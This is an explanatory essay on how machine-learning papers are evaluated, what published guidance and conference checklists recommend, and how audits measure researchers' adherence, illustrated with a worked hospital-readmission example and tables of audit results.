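# The gap between recommended and actual evaluation practice in machine-learning research

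## How machine-learning results are tested and what good practice asks

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In a typical research paper, the authors propose a new method, run it and some older ones on the same data, and compare the scores. These scores are usually the main evidence that the new method works well, so it matters a lot how the authors produced them.

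Researchers have written plenty of advice on how to run such a comparison. Audits, which check a sample of published papers against a list of recommended practices, find that many papers skip parts of this advice. Walking through one experiment helps show which parts.

### One experiment, from data to results table

Suppose a team has built a new classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and wants to show that it beats an older one. The task is to predict from the record of a hospital stay whether the patient will be back within 30 days. The team has 10,000 records, and 1,000 of those stays led to a readmission. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

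The team first splits the data into a training set of 7,000 records, from which the classifier learns; a validation set of 1,500, on which the team compares settings; and a test set of 1,500, which it does not use until the end. A model can memorise its training examples, so its score on them is weak evidence of how well it will do on new patients. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for new researchers, also recommends splitting the data before processing it and keeping all of a patient's records in the same set. Both rules guard against leakage, in which the model gets information it would not have in real use, inflating its test score.

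Many teams never make this split themselves, because they use a benchmark, which is a shared dataset with a rule for scoring methods on it. Benchmarks make papers easier to compare, but a fixed test set becomes less reliable as researchers reuse it. Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022) warn in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* that researchers who keep trying to beat the same benchmark end up unintentionally fitting their methods to it.

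Next comes the metric, the formula that turns the classifier's outputs into a score. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor choice here, since a program that always answers "no readmission" is right 90% of the time. Say the new classifier flags 200 of the 1,500 test stays, and 90 of those patients do return, out of 150 who return in all. Its precision (the share of flags that were right) is 90/200, or 0.45, and its recall (the share of readmissions it caught) is 90/150, or 0.60. A common way to combine the two is the F1 score:

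F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.51

This classifier's accuracy is 88.7%, lower than that of the program that never flags anyone. Krishnamachari advises choosing a main metric before running any experiments, based on the task and how serious each kind of error is. A team that chooses afterwards can pick whichever metric makes its results look best.

The older classifier is the baseline, the existing or simple method that the team compares with the new one. Krishnamachari tells authors to choose the strongest reasonable alternative, because beating a weak one proves almost nothing. Even a good method makes a weak baseline if its settings are badly chosen. In *REFORMS*, a reporting standard for scientific work that uses machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) want authors to describe how they trained and optimised the baselines as well as the new method.

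Those settings, called hyperparameters, include how fast the program adjusts itself and how many times it goes through the training data. Tuning means trying different values and keeping the ones that score best. Researchers should tune on the validation set and use the same procedure for both classifiers. The cut-off above which the classifier flags a patient also counts as a setting. Ulmer and colleagues point out that data used to make choices can no longer serve as test data.

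The best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If the team tries twenty equally good settings, and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score will on average be about 0.056 above the true value. In practice, the scores rise and fall together to some extent because the team tests every setting on the same patients. The real inflation would therefore be smaller, but it could still be larger than a modest improvement.

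Training itself involves chance as well. The program typically starts from random numbers and sees the examples in random order, and a random seed is the number that fixes that sequence. The team trains each classifier with ten different seeds, so that it does not mistake one fortunate run for a better method. Krishnamachari calls ten a practical floor and thirty comfortable. The results table then looks like this:

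| | Mean F1 over ten seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| New classifier | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Difference, new minus old | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The last step is to say how far the difference could be due to chance. The usual tool is a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that, if the team repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true difference. For n runs with standard deviation s, the formula is:

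mean difference ± t × s/√n

With ten runs, t is 2.262, which gives an interval from about −0.01 to 0.05. The interval includes zero, so the team can't yet say that the new classifier is better. By Krishnamachari's rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size requires roughly 8/(difference/s)² runs. Here that comes to 32 seeds.

Even 32 seeds would only account for randomness in training. Every run uses the same 1,500 test stays, and a different 1,500 would have given different scores. Kapoor and colleagues list the choice of training data, the choice of test data and the training process as separate sources of uncertainty. For the test data, Krishnamachari recommends a bootstrap, in which the team redraws the test examples at random with repeats allowed, scores both classifiers on each redraw, and checks how much the difference between their scores varies. If some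 patients have several stays in the test set, the team should redraw patients rather than individual stays.

Krishnamachari illustrates how much these practices change a paper's claim with two sentences about a single experiment on job scheduling, the order in which a computer takes up its tasks. The weak version reports that one scheduler cut the average delay by 60%, which could be a real gain but could equally be the result of one lucky seed or an unrealistic workload. The strong version reports a cut of 63% to 92% over 30 seeds and four levels of load, and describes the conditions under which the advantage shrinks.

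### Where the recommendations come from

Some of the advice comes from methodological papers like the two above. Krishnamachari condenses the tutorial into ten criteria that any result should meet before it "leaves your laptop". Ulmer and colleagues gathered scattered proposals from language-processing research and marked some as minimum requirements, such as reporting the mean and standard deviation over several runs.

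Nineteen researchers from computer science, data science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine agreed on the REFORMS checklist, which has 32 items in eight modules. The modules cover a study's goals, reproducibility, data quality, preprocessing, modelling, leakage, metrics and uncertainty, and the limits of the findings. Baselines, tuning and data splits fall under modelling. The group left authors and referees to decide which items apply to a given study.

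REFORMS fits awkwardly with the papers that most audits of machine learning would look at. It is intended for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as how predictable people's lives are. It explicitly excludes papers that aim to improve machine-learning methods, though it says that parts of it could be valuable for them. The items on splits, tuning, baselines and uncertainty seem to apply to methods papers without trouble, since the errors they guard against are the same. The items on which population a claim covers apply less well, because a methods paper often claims only that one method beats another on a benchmark.

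Conferences have their own checklists, on which authors declare what they did. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced one in 2019, and its *Main Track Handbook* (2026) makes it compulsory. Governments have started to write guidance too. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests of language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for evaluating AI as "only beginning to emerge".

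The broadest attempt to collect recommendations on evaluation practice is by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, a format for presenting AI test results with the details a reader needs to interpret them. To decide what the format should contain, they screened 748 candidate sources, kept 52 papers from 2020 to 2025, and extracted 730 separate recommendations. Two reviewers independently sorted each recommendation and mostly agreed.

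Of the 730 items, 44% concern reporting and transparency, 26% the design of the test, 22% metrics and scoring, and 21% reliability and validity, which includes statistical uncertainty. An item could fall under several headings. These figures show which topics the literature covers most, but not how many papers raise each one, because the average paper contributed about 14 items and a long one could contribute many more. Reuel and colleagues take the pattern to mean that experts see the weaknesses of AI evaluation as failures of disclosure more than of practice.

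The review also led to a checklist, and it can be set beside the other three documents:

| Practice | Kapoor and colleagues | Ulmer and colleagues | Krishnamachari | Reuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data split | Report the split; show that only training data shaped the model | Use each part only for its own purpose | Split before any processing, and by patient or user where records are related | Explain how tuning, test and held-out data stay apart |
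| Tuning | Give details of the search | Report the ranges, number of trials and final settings | State the procedure and apply it to baselines too | No separate item on reporting the search |
| Baseline | Justify that the baselines are appropriate | Try simple baselines to gauge the task | Use the strongest reasonable alternative | Explain the choice and keep conditions comparable |
| Metric | Justify that it suits the task | Keep it consistent across experiments | Choose it in advance, to match the cost of errors | Explain why it fits and what the alternatives were |
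| Uncertainty | Give estimates and say how they were calculated | Report mean and standard deviation over several runs | Use several seeds and 95% confidence intervals | Quantify it and justify the sample size |

Recommended practice has a fairly definite core: researchers should keep the test data separate, tune on other data and report how, compare against a suitable baseline, choose a metric that fits the task, and state the uncertainty. The sources differ more in how much they ask. Krishnamachari tells authors to use a strong baseline, while REFORMS asks them to justify the one they used, so a paper could satisfy REFORMS with a weaker baseline. The sources also agree less on significance tests, which estimate how easily chance alone could produce a difference. Ulmer and colleagues recommend either a test or a Bayesian analysis. Kapoor and colleagues ask only that authors who use a test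 justify it, and they warn that reliance on such tests has led to false conclusions.

The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the documents borrow from one another. REFORMS builds on three older checklists, one of them from NeurIPS. Krishnamachari draws on a report about the NeurIPS reproducibility programme, and REFORMS is one of the 52 papers in the review by Reuel and colleagues. This overlap weakens the agreement as evidence that the advice is right, but it matters much less for establishing what the field expects of authors.

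### How a conference reviews a paper

Much of the field's work appears at conferences, which select papers by peer review. Other researchers read each submission and advise on whether to accept it. At NeurIPS, authors submit up to nine pages of main text, plus references, the checklist and optional appendices. Reviewers and authors don't learn each other's names. An area chair, a more senior researcher, oversees the reviews of each paper and recommends a decision.

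NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) gave reviewers from May 29 to June 25, 2026 to write their reviews. Authors saw the reviews on July 22 and had five days to write a first reply. Discussion ran into August, and decisions were due on September 24. Authors could report new results in their reply but could not submit a revised paper during this period.

Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. Testing counts mainly towards quality, for which NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) have reviewers consider whether experiments or theory support the claims well. Reviewers also give an overall score from 1 to 6, where a borderline paper's strengths can outweigh flaws such as "limited evaluation", according to the handbook. An honest "no" on the checklist is not usually a reason to reject a paper either.

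None of this requires reviewers to run the code. NeurIPS encourages authors to upload code with ordinary papers, but reviewers need not read the supplementary material, and NeurIPS warns those who want to run code to use a secure environment. The rules are stricter in the track for datasets and evaluations, where authors must release the code if their main contribution is software. For empirical analyses in that track, NeurIPS asks reviewers to consider whether a reader can judge the claims without running anything. Reviewers can rate themselves "fairly confident", a level that the review form defines partly by the words "Math/other details were not carefully checked".

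Reviewers have several papers to review in four weeks, so they probably seldom run code. Kapoor and colleagues describe one serious attempt, in which two editors of a special issue of the journal *Socius* tried to confirm that the code and data behind each of its 12 papers produced the published results. After 13 months and dozens of emails with the authors, they had succeeded for seven papers.

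## What counts as a gap between recommendation and practice

Studies that find researchers falling short of good practice measure different things. Some compare papers with published advice. Others compare papers with their authors' opinions, completed checklists, or released code. These comparisons support different conclusions, but their results are easy to confuse.

In the simplest sense, a gap exists whenever authors leave out a recommended practice that applies to their paper. A practice counts as recommended if it is called for in published guidance, in a conference's rules or by the field's methodologists.

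### Four comparisons

Suppose the team with the hospital data had trained each classifier only once and reported F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.49, with no interval. An auditor can compare this paper with Ulmer and colleagues' advice to report several runs, and record that the team didn't follow it. Such an audit needs only the papers and a list of practices. It can show how common a practice is, but not whether the authors agreed with it. The team may never have come across the advice, or may have thought it mistaken.

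The result also depends heavily on how long the list of practices is. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a survey of 400 papers from two AI conferences, none of which documented everything needed to reproduce the work. Long lists are hard to satisfy in full, even when most papers follow each practice. If authors followed each of 20 practices 80% of the time, independently, only about 1% of papers would follow all 20. It is much more informative to report the adherence rate for a single practice, which is the share of papers that followed it among those to which it applies.

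Finding out whether researchers neglect advice they believe in requires asking them and then checking their own papers. One survey put such questions to authors in computer security. The answers and the papers need to come from the same people. Suppose 90% of a group of authors endorse repeated runs, and 30% of the same group included them in their papers. Then at least 60% endorse the practice but didn't follow it. That minimum doesn't follow if the 90% comes from a different group. Even a matched survey has weaknesses, because authors may have changed their minds since writing the paper, and the author who replies may not have run the experiments.

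A checklist gives a more direct test because it records the authors' own statements about a particular paper. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, reprinted in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), authors should answer "yes" on error bars if error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests accompany at least the experiments behind the main claims. They should also state which source of variation the bars capture and how they calculated them. If the hospital team ticked "yes", any reader could see that the answer was wrong.

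*ReviewerGPT?* (2023) includes a small check of this kind. A graduate student examined 119 items that authors had answered "yes" across 15 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2022. The student agreed with 86.6% of the answers, leaving 16 mismatches. In one, the authors answered that they had discussed possible harms to society, but their paper discussed only possible benefits. The student deferred to the authors on unfamiliar details, which probably raised the agreement rate, but some authors may have revised their papers after filling in the form, which could have lowered it. The check is therefore better evidence that wrong answers occur than of how often they occur.

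Wrong answers aren't necessarily dishonest. In 2019, 3% of NeurIPS submissions had an answer other than "yes" on an item that the organisers expected every paper to meet. The organisers suggest in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) that some authors had read the question differently.

Other answers look careless. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. In 281 of the 1,809 checklists from the main track, or 15.5%, authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depended on it. For example, they might say they hadn't used or created any scientific artifacts, such as datasets, and then say they had documented them. (The abstract puts the share of contradictory checklists at 6%, but the counts in the body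 give the higher figure.) Such contradictions cast doubt on the form but don't show what the authors did in their experiments. Outsiders couldn't study an earlier language-processing checklist this way because the completed forms stayed private, according to *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023).

Comparing a paper's text with its code can uncover faults that neither the text nor the checklist reveals. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) gives the example of code that trains a model on test data when the paper doesn't mention it. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 mismatches from 72 papers, using complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce results. Some code did something different from what the text described, some included an important step that the text omitted, and some lacked a step that the text included.

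Baumgärtner and Gurevych searched for known problems, so their count doesn't show how common mismatches are. About half of the cases concern the method's algorithm or the quantity it minimises in training, and don't necessarily involve a fault in the testing. In one case, the code squeezed two quantities into the range 0 to 1, while the paper's formula left them unrestricted.

A mismatch between a paper's text and its released code does not prove that the authors departed from the method they described, because the released code may not be the code that produced the results. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), a study of bioinformatics software, describes authors who had uploaded an earlier version of their code by mistake. Some of the code that Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined came from other people who had reimplemented the method.

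Only comparing papers with their authors' own views or checklist answers can show that researchers fail to do what they endorse or declare. An audit against published guidance could find that 80% of papers lack error bars without showing that any author was inconsistent.

### Fraud, failed reproduction and questionable practices

Fraud is a separate problem, because someone who makes up results can appear to follow every recommendation, including by reporting a confidence interval calculated from invented runs. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* points out that a fabricator could fill in the REFORMS checklist as easily as anyone else.

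Reproducibility is also a poor guide to how well the authors tested their method. Hicsonmez and colleagues use a common definition: a result is reproducible if an independent team can obtain it with the original authors' code and data. If the hospital team had tuned on its test set, anyone who reran the code on the same data would get the same inflated score. And if the patient records are private, an independent team may be unable to reproduce the result even though the experiment was sound.

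Hicsonmez and colleagues also report that a researcher named Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. Raff succeeded with 63.5% of them overall, and with 85% of those whose authors helped. The difference suggests that some failures came from unclear descriptions, though authors with solid results may also have been more willing to help.

Psychologists use the term "questionable research practices" for conduct that falls between fraud and sound work. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, place these practices in a "gray area of acceptable practice" and give the example of excluding data points by rules chosen after the fact. Leech and colleagues (2024) list 43 such practices for machine learning in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, emphasizing how researchers test language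 models on public benchmarks. They separately discuss decisions that make research hard for others to reproduce or audit.

Many questionable practices are also gaps, such as tuning the new method carefully and the baseline barely at all. Questionable practices usually make the result look better, but a gap doesn't have to. For example, a team that reports plain accuracy out of habit has ignored advice, even if its method would have looked better on F1.

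A survey can measure how many researchers admit to a practice or how often they repeat it, and the two estimates can differ greatly. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) reports that 67% of the more than 2,000 psychologists surveyed by John and colleagues admitted to selective reporting, and it proposes a similar survey for machine learning. Fiedler (2015) objected to John and colleagues' interpretation of their results. Asking people how often they had repeated each practice lowered the estimates by orders of magnitude.

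Xie and colleagues' estimates, reported in PSU Psychology's *Prevalence of QRPs*, are also below 67%. They estimate that 12.5% of researchers had engaged in at least one questionable practice and that 2.9% had fabricated, falsified or plagiarised. All of these surveys measure people's behaviour, often over a whole career, whereas an audit counts papers. A researcher who skipped error bars in one of twenty papers would count fully in a survey, but an audit would count only one of the twenty papers as lacking them.

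### Tests that are sound but too narrow

Authors can follow all the usual advice and still answer too narrow a question. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation failures and sorted the failures into two groups. The first group affects internal validity, which is whether a comparison on a single benchmark is sound. A weak baseline, for example, damages it. The second affects external validity, which is whether progress on that benchmark carries over to other data or to the real task.

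One of their examples involves programs that looked for collapsed lungs in X-ray images. Most of the positive training images also showed a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, and the programs learned to spot the drain. They did much worse on new diagnoses, where a doctor would most want help. A clean data split, a well-tuned baseline and ten random seeds would not have exposed the problem if most of the positive test images also showed a drain.

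Liao and colleagues write that the field knows the criteria for internal validity well but has only recently begun to study external validity in detail. Authors often have no agreed practice to depart from. In a sample of 103 benchmarking papers from 2016 to 2021, the average paper used 4.1 datasets and 2.2 metrics, but Liao and colleagues declined to name a correct number. A reviewer could fairly object that two datasets are too few to support a broad claim, but using two is a gap between recommendation and practice only if someone has recommended more.

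In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found both kinds of problem among 100 papers on language processing and 100 on computer vision from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. For each paper, they recorded the metrics, whether the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, whether the paper reported significance or error bars, and whether it analysed errors or showed examples of the model's behaviour. They settled on a shared set of labels through rounds of coding and discussion, but they divided the papers among themselves by field, so the coding of a paper may reflect one reader's judgement.

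Hutchinson and colleagues use "evaluation gaps" to mean the difference between what research papers measure and what someone deciding whether to use a model would need to know. Of the 195 papers that tested a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 used any other kind. Many relied on metrics that treat different errors alike. F1, for instance, stays the same if the numbers of false alarms and missed cases are swapped, though a hospital might care far more about one than the other. Their criticism is mostly that these evaluations are narrow, and they accept that such tests suit research that aims to compare learning methods.

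Their counts of significance and error bars bear more directly on recommended practice:

| Conference | Papers that tested a model | Reported significance | Reported error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL (language processing) | 97 | 24 | 10 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 73 | 0 | 6 |
| MICCAI (medical imaging) | 25 | 7 | 10 |
| All | 195 | 31 | 26 |

At least 138 of the 195 papers (71%) reported neither, and more if any paper reported both. The coding was also generous, since it counted any confidence interval or variation across runs as error bars. The totals depend on how many papers came from each conference, so they aren't estimates for the whole field, but the zero for CVPR is striking.

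Hutchinson and colleagues also found that authors fairly often wrote "significantly better" without reporting a statistical test. They didn't count the phrase alone as reporting significance. These authors may have meant only "a lot better", but a reader who knows the technical meaning could easily assume that they had ruled out chance.

### Hard cases

The definition of a gap should take into account when each recommendation was made. REFORMS appeared in 2023, so it would be unfair to say that authors in 2019 ignored it. They could still have ignored an older source of the same advice, so an auditor should check when each practice was first recommended. Hutchinson and colleagues found no fairness analyses, which compare how well a model works for different groups of people, in the papers they reviewed, and note that concern about fairness was already widespread when those papers appeared.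 That is a reasonable criticism of the field, but general awareness of a problem is weaker than a recommendation to test for it. An auditor can still apply today's recommendations to old papers to judge how strong their evidence is, but the result shouldn't be read as showing that researchers ignored advice.

Another awkward case is a fault that the authors openly admit. NeurIPS asks authors to justify each checklist answer in one or two sentences, according to the instructions in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) gives the instructions for an AI assistant that the conference tried out for authors in 2024. They allow a "no" with a proper reason, such as that error bars would take too much computing. A paper with that answer still lacks error bars, so it should lower the adherence rate. But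 its authors have declared nothing false, so they should be counted separately from those who ticked "yes" and left the error bars out.

The reasons vary a lot in quality. Of the 2,074 "no" answers Jinnath and Zhao examined, 44.9% had a reason of ten words or fewer, or no reason. Word count is a crude measure of quality, since a short reason can be a good one. Many of the questions were also about ethics rather than testing.

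Authors may also follow a practice without mentioning it. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), an audit of how papers describe training data labelled by people, counted "no information" as "no" when summarising its results. That makes sense for an audit of reporting, but it would be misleading for a practice such as tuning the baseline. If 40 papers out of 100 state that the authors tuned the baseline, 10 state that they didn't, and 50 don't mention it, the adherence rate for reporting is 50%, but the rate for tuning could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

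Finally, some recommended practices are impossible for some researchers. Those who test a company's language model usually can't check whether the test questions were in its training data if the company keeps that data secret. Publishing the trained model doesn't solve this, since Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that its parameters alone reveal little about what data went into it. It seems wrong to count the missing check as a gap. The researchers can still disclose that they couldn't make it, write new questions, or use a model with public training data if their research question allows. It does count as a gap if they skip recommended steps that were open to them or present the score as though they had ruled out leakage. Expense is harder to judge, because ten training runs may be trivial for one team and far beyond another's budget.

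## How the gap is measured

An audit measures what share of a set of papers followed each practice. The auditors choose which papers to read, write a form with a question for each practice, and have someone fill it in for every paper. Researchers have audited computer-security papers, 445 language-model benchmarks and 769 machine-translation papers in broadly this way. Choices made at each step can change the result a lot.

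In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) reviewed 20 years of criticism of how researchers test programs that generate text, such as summarisers and translators. They drew up recommendations and checked 66 papers from 2021 against a list of 29 practices. They published their rating instructions along with their results, so readers can follow the audit closely.

### Choosing the papers

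Gehrmann and colleagues selected papers from ACL, EMNLP and INLG, three language-processing conferences, if the title mentioned a text-generation problem. They dropped papers that didn't present results from a model. They made no special effort to include translation papers, but the sample contained 10 to 15 of them, which inflated the share of papers that tested a language other than English to about 29%.

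A random draw guards against accidents like this. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined research on programs that learn which parts of a piece of software are most likely to contain bugs. They searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and got 7,375 results for 2019 to 2023. They then shuffled the results within each year and worked through them until they had 20 suitable papers per year. They looked at 469 papers, of which 354 were irrelevant and 14 unavailable, which left a sample of 101, including one paper they had used for training. Since 21.5% of the papers they looked at were suitable, they estimate that the search results contain about 1,585 suitable papers.

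Destefanis and colleagues took 20 papers from every year, so an article from a year with many publications was less likely to be selected than one from a year with few. This contradicts their statement that every article had an equal chance of selection. They could correct for the difference by giving more weight to years with more publications. They chose equal numbers because this makes it easier to look for change over time, and they found no sign of improvement.

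An audit's results also depend on where the auditors search. The 101 papers came from 74 journals and conferences. Twenty-five of the papers had no citations, and two contained odd phrases such as "novel insects" for "new bugs", which usually come from running text through translation software to get past plagiarism checks. The audit therefore covers a whole literature, including its weakest outlets, whereas Gehrmann and colleagues cover three established conferences. Any difference between the two sets of percentages would partly reflect the choice of venues.

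### What earns a "yes"

Gehrmann and colleagues recorded whether a practice appeared in a paper, without judging how well it was done. They marked "yes" for any significance test on human ratings, even if it was the wrong test. They also marked "yes" for baselines if the paper reported training or reimplementing methods from earlier work, however little those methods had been tuned.

Recording only whether a paper used a practice gives an upper bound on good practice, because papers that used it badly are counted along with those that used it well. In this audit, 12 papers reported a significance test on human ratings. If four of them had used an unsuitable test, the audit would still record 12, even though only eight had used a sound one.

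The bound isn't strict, because a rater can overlook a sentence and authors can follow a practice without writing it down. A few of the questions were also fairly demanding. For example, to get a "yes" for explaining its metrics, a paper had to give a reason for using each one beyond its use in previous work.

Small differences in how a criterion is worded can change whether a paper meets it. Gehrmann and colleagues gave a "yes" for any error analysis, or even a few examples of the model failing, and 15 of the 66 papers qualified. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) applied a much stricter standard to 12 papers that had introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of those benchmarks were for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. For full marks on failures, a paper had to name categories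 of failure, count the cases in each, and connect them to particular tasks. A paragraph about the model's typical mistakes could earn a "yes" in the first audit but would not get full marks in the second.

### Raters and how far they agree

If two people fill in the form separately for the same papers, the auditors can see how much the answers depend on who is reading. The percentage of matching answers is a poor guide to this. When almost no paper follows a practice, two raters who answer "no" without reading anything will agree nearly every time. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, allows for that:

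alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that the raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. For two raters answering yes or no, the observed disagreement is the share of papers on which they differ. The expected disagreement is the probability that two answers differ when drawn at random from both raters' combined answers.

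Suppose two raters code 100 papers and disagree on ten. If 100 of their 200 answers are "yes", the expected disagreement is 2 × 100 × 100 / (200 × 199), or 0.503, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.503 = 0.80. If only 20 of the 200 answers are "yes", the expected disagreement falls to 0.181 and alpha to 0.45. The raters still agree on 90% of the papers, but at least one of them answered "yes" for 15 papers, and they agree on only five of those. By a common rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.80 is reliable and anything below about 0.67 is too low to support even tentative conclusions. Alpha also works with more than two raters, or when some raters skipped papers.

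Rating errors distort estimates most for rare practices. If 5% of papers follow a practice, and a rater misjudges 5% of the papers that follow it and 5% of those that don't, the rater will record a "yes" for 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of papers, nearly double the true rate.

Destefanis and colleagues coded the papers with reasonable care. All of them coded one paper independently, compared answers and refined their guidance. Two of them then read each of the other papers separately and resolved their disagreements. This should make the final answers more accurate, but alpha has to be calculated from the answers they gave before resolving disagreements.

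Gehrmann and colleagues had only one person code each paper, so nobody can calculate alpha for their audit. They discussed the definitions in advance and refined unclear ones. They still warn that the percentages could be a few points off and rely only on overall trends.

The pilot by Moghadasi and Ghaderi has a weaker design. One person scored all 12 papers in a single pass, starting without written rules, but by the fourth paper disputed cases had made them necessary. The pair had planned to cover 15 papers but dropped some they couldn't read properly, and for two of the 12 they relied on the abstract and the code repository.

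They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on how fully it identified the benchmark, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost and the failures. The agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and the four older benchmarks 0.66. With so few papers and only one rater, the size of that difference is not very reliable. Their finding that none of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models in any form is more reliable, because noticing a missing figure takes little judgement.

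### From answers to an adherence rate

Some questions don't apply to every paper. Researchers often ask people to rate generated text, for example, but a paper without such ratings has nothing to test for significance. The adherence rate leaves these papers out:

adherence rate = yes / (yes + no)

Here are some of Gehrmann and colleagues' results. The "not applicable" column is the total of 66 papers minus the "yes" and "no" answers.

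| Practice | Yes | No | Not applicable | Adherence rate | "Yes" as a share of all 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run the most suitable baselines | 40 | 19 | 7 | 67.8% | 60.6% |
| Explain the choice of metrics | 20 | 46 | 0 | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Have people rate the output | 48 | 18 | 0 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Test those ratings for significance | 12 | 36 | 18 | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Estimate effect size or do a power analysis | 0 | 48 | 18 | 0% | 0% |
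| Fix problems in the dataset and release the new version | 3 | 10 | 53 | 23.1% | 4.5% |

The last row shows how much the choice of denominator can change a result. The question of whether a paper released a corrected dataset applied to just 13 papers, so it would be misleading to say that only 4.5% of papers released one.

A practice that doesn't appear in a small sample may still occur in the wider literature. None of the 48 papers with human ratings mentioned a power analysis, which is a calculation of how much data a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. If a share p of all such papers mentioned one, the probability of finding none in a random sample of 48 would be (1 − p)^48. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.06, so zero out of 48 is compatible, at the one-sided 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 6%.

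The 25% rate for significance tests is similarly imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 39%. Both intervals assume the 66 papers were a random sample from a larger literature, which they weren't. The power-analysis result is still fairly damning, because even 6% would be very low.

Gehrmann and colleagues also give two inconsistent summary figures. They report that 36.7% of their 2,046 judgments were positive, but that the average paper scored 27.3%. If every paper had a score out of 31, the two percentages would have to be equal. The other figures suggest this scale, since 2,046 is 66 × 31 and the lowest and highest scores, 6.5% and 58.1%, match 2/31 and 18/31. However, the published table lists only 29 practices.

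The 36.7% looks like the mistaken figure, because it would require about 751 positive judgments and the table contains 534. Even if all 66 papers had followed both of the unlisted practices, the total would be only 666.

The 27.3% probably comes from counting "not applicable" as "no". The appendix explains when raters should choose "not applicable", but not how those answers affect a paper's score. In the published table, "yes" makes up 32.4% of the "yes" and "no" answers, but only 27.9% of all 1,914 possible answers. Counting "not applicable" as "no" seems unfair to some papers. A paper without human ratings would get a "no" for that, and seven more for not documenting, analysing or releasing them. The rates for individual practices avoid this problem and are more useful than either summary figure.

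In a small audit, one such decision can noticeably change a paper's score. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software problems, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave the paper that introduced it a zero in the category for describing the software around the model. They acknowledge that another rater could reasonably have chosen "not applicable", since the paper tested models directly. If the other four scores all applied, leaving this one out would have raised the paper's average by 25%.

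"Unclear" needs different treatment, because the question applies but the paper gives too little information to answer it. Destefanis and colleagues looked for evidence that authors had tested their programs on data kept apart from training. They answered "yes" for 66 papers, "no" for 24, "unclear" for seven and "not applicable" for four. Leaving out the unclear papers gives a rate of 73%. The true rate among the 97 relevant papers could be from 68% to 75%, depending on what those seven teams did.

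### Adding up the faults

Destefanis and colleagues also counted faults, which they call issues. They found 427 in the 101 papers, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none.

| Issue | Papers |
|---|---|
| No link to code | 82 |
| Metrics the auditors consider unreliable | 68 |
| Results given without their spread | 59 |
| Article behind a paywall | 50 |
| No comparison with guessing | 43 |
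| Too little detail to reproduce the work | 42 |
| No precise link to data | 34 |
| No clear test on unseen data | 31 |
| Many significance tests without correction | 18 |

The total of 427 issues overstates the problems with testing, because only 219 of them concern the design or conduct of the experiment. A paywall, for example, doesn't affect whether the authors tested their method properly. The finding that only one paper had no issues is also less striking than it seems, because 82 papers had no link to code, so at most 19 could have been free of issues even before their experiments were examined.

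Some of the counts depend on disputed advice or on how the auditors handled exceptions. The auditors treat F1 as unreliable for binary classification, partly because it ignores the cases a program correctly leaves unflagged. F1 appeared in 61 of the 97 papers that sorted software into categories. Researchers who care mainly about the rare category may not mind this omission, and they would count far fewer faults.

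The table may slightly overstate how many papers lacked a metric that shows whether a program beats guessing. Of the 97 papers, 58 used one, which leaves 39 that didn't. The table lists 43, which is all 101 papers minus the 58. The auditors may have counted four papers that predicted quantities, such as the number of bugs, as failing a test designed for categories.

Eighteen papers ran multiple significance tests without correcting for them. Researchers who run many tests need a stricter threshold because some results will probably look significant by chance. Only 46 papers needed this correction, so 39% of them lacked it, a larger problem than the count of 18 may suggest.

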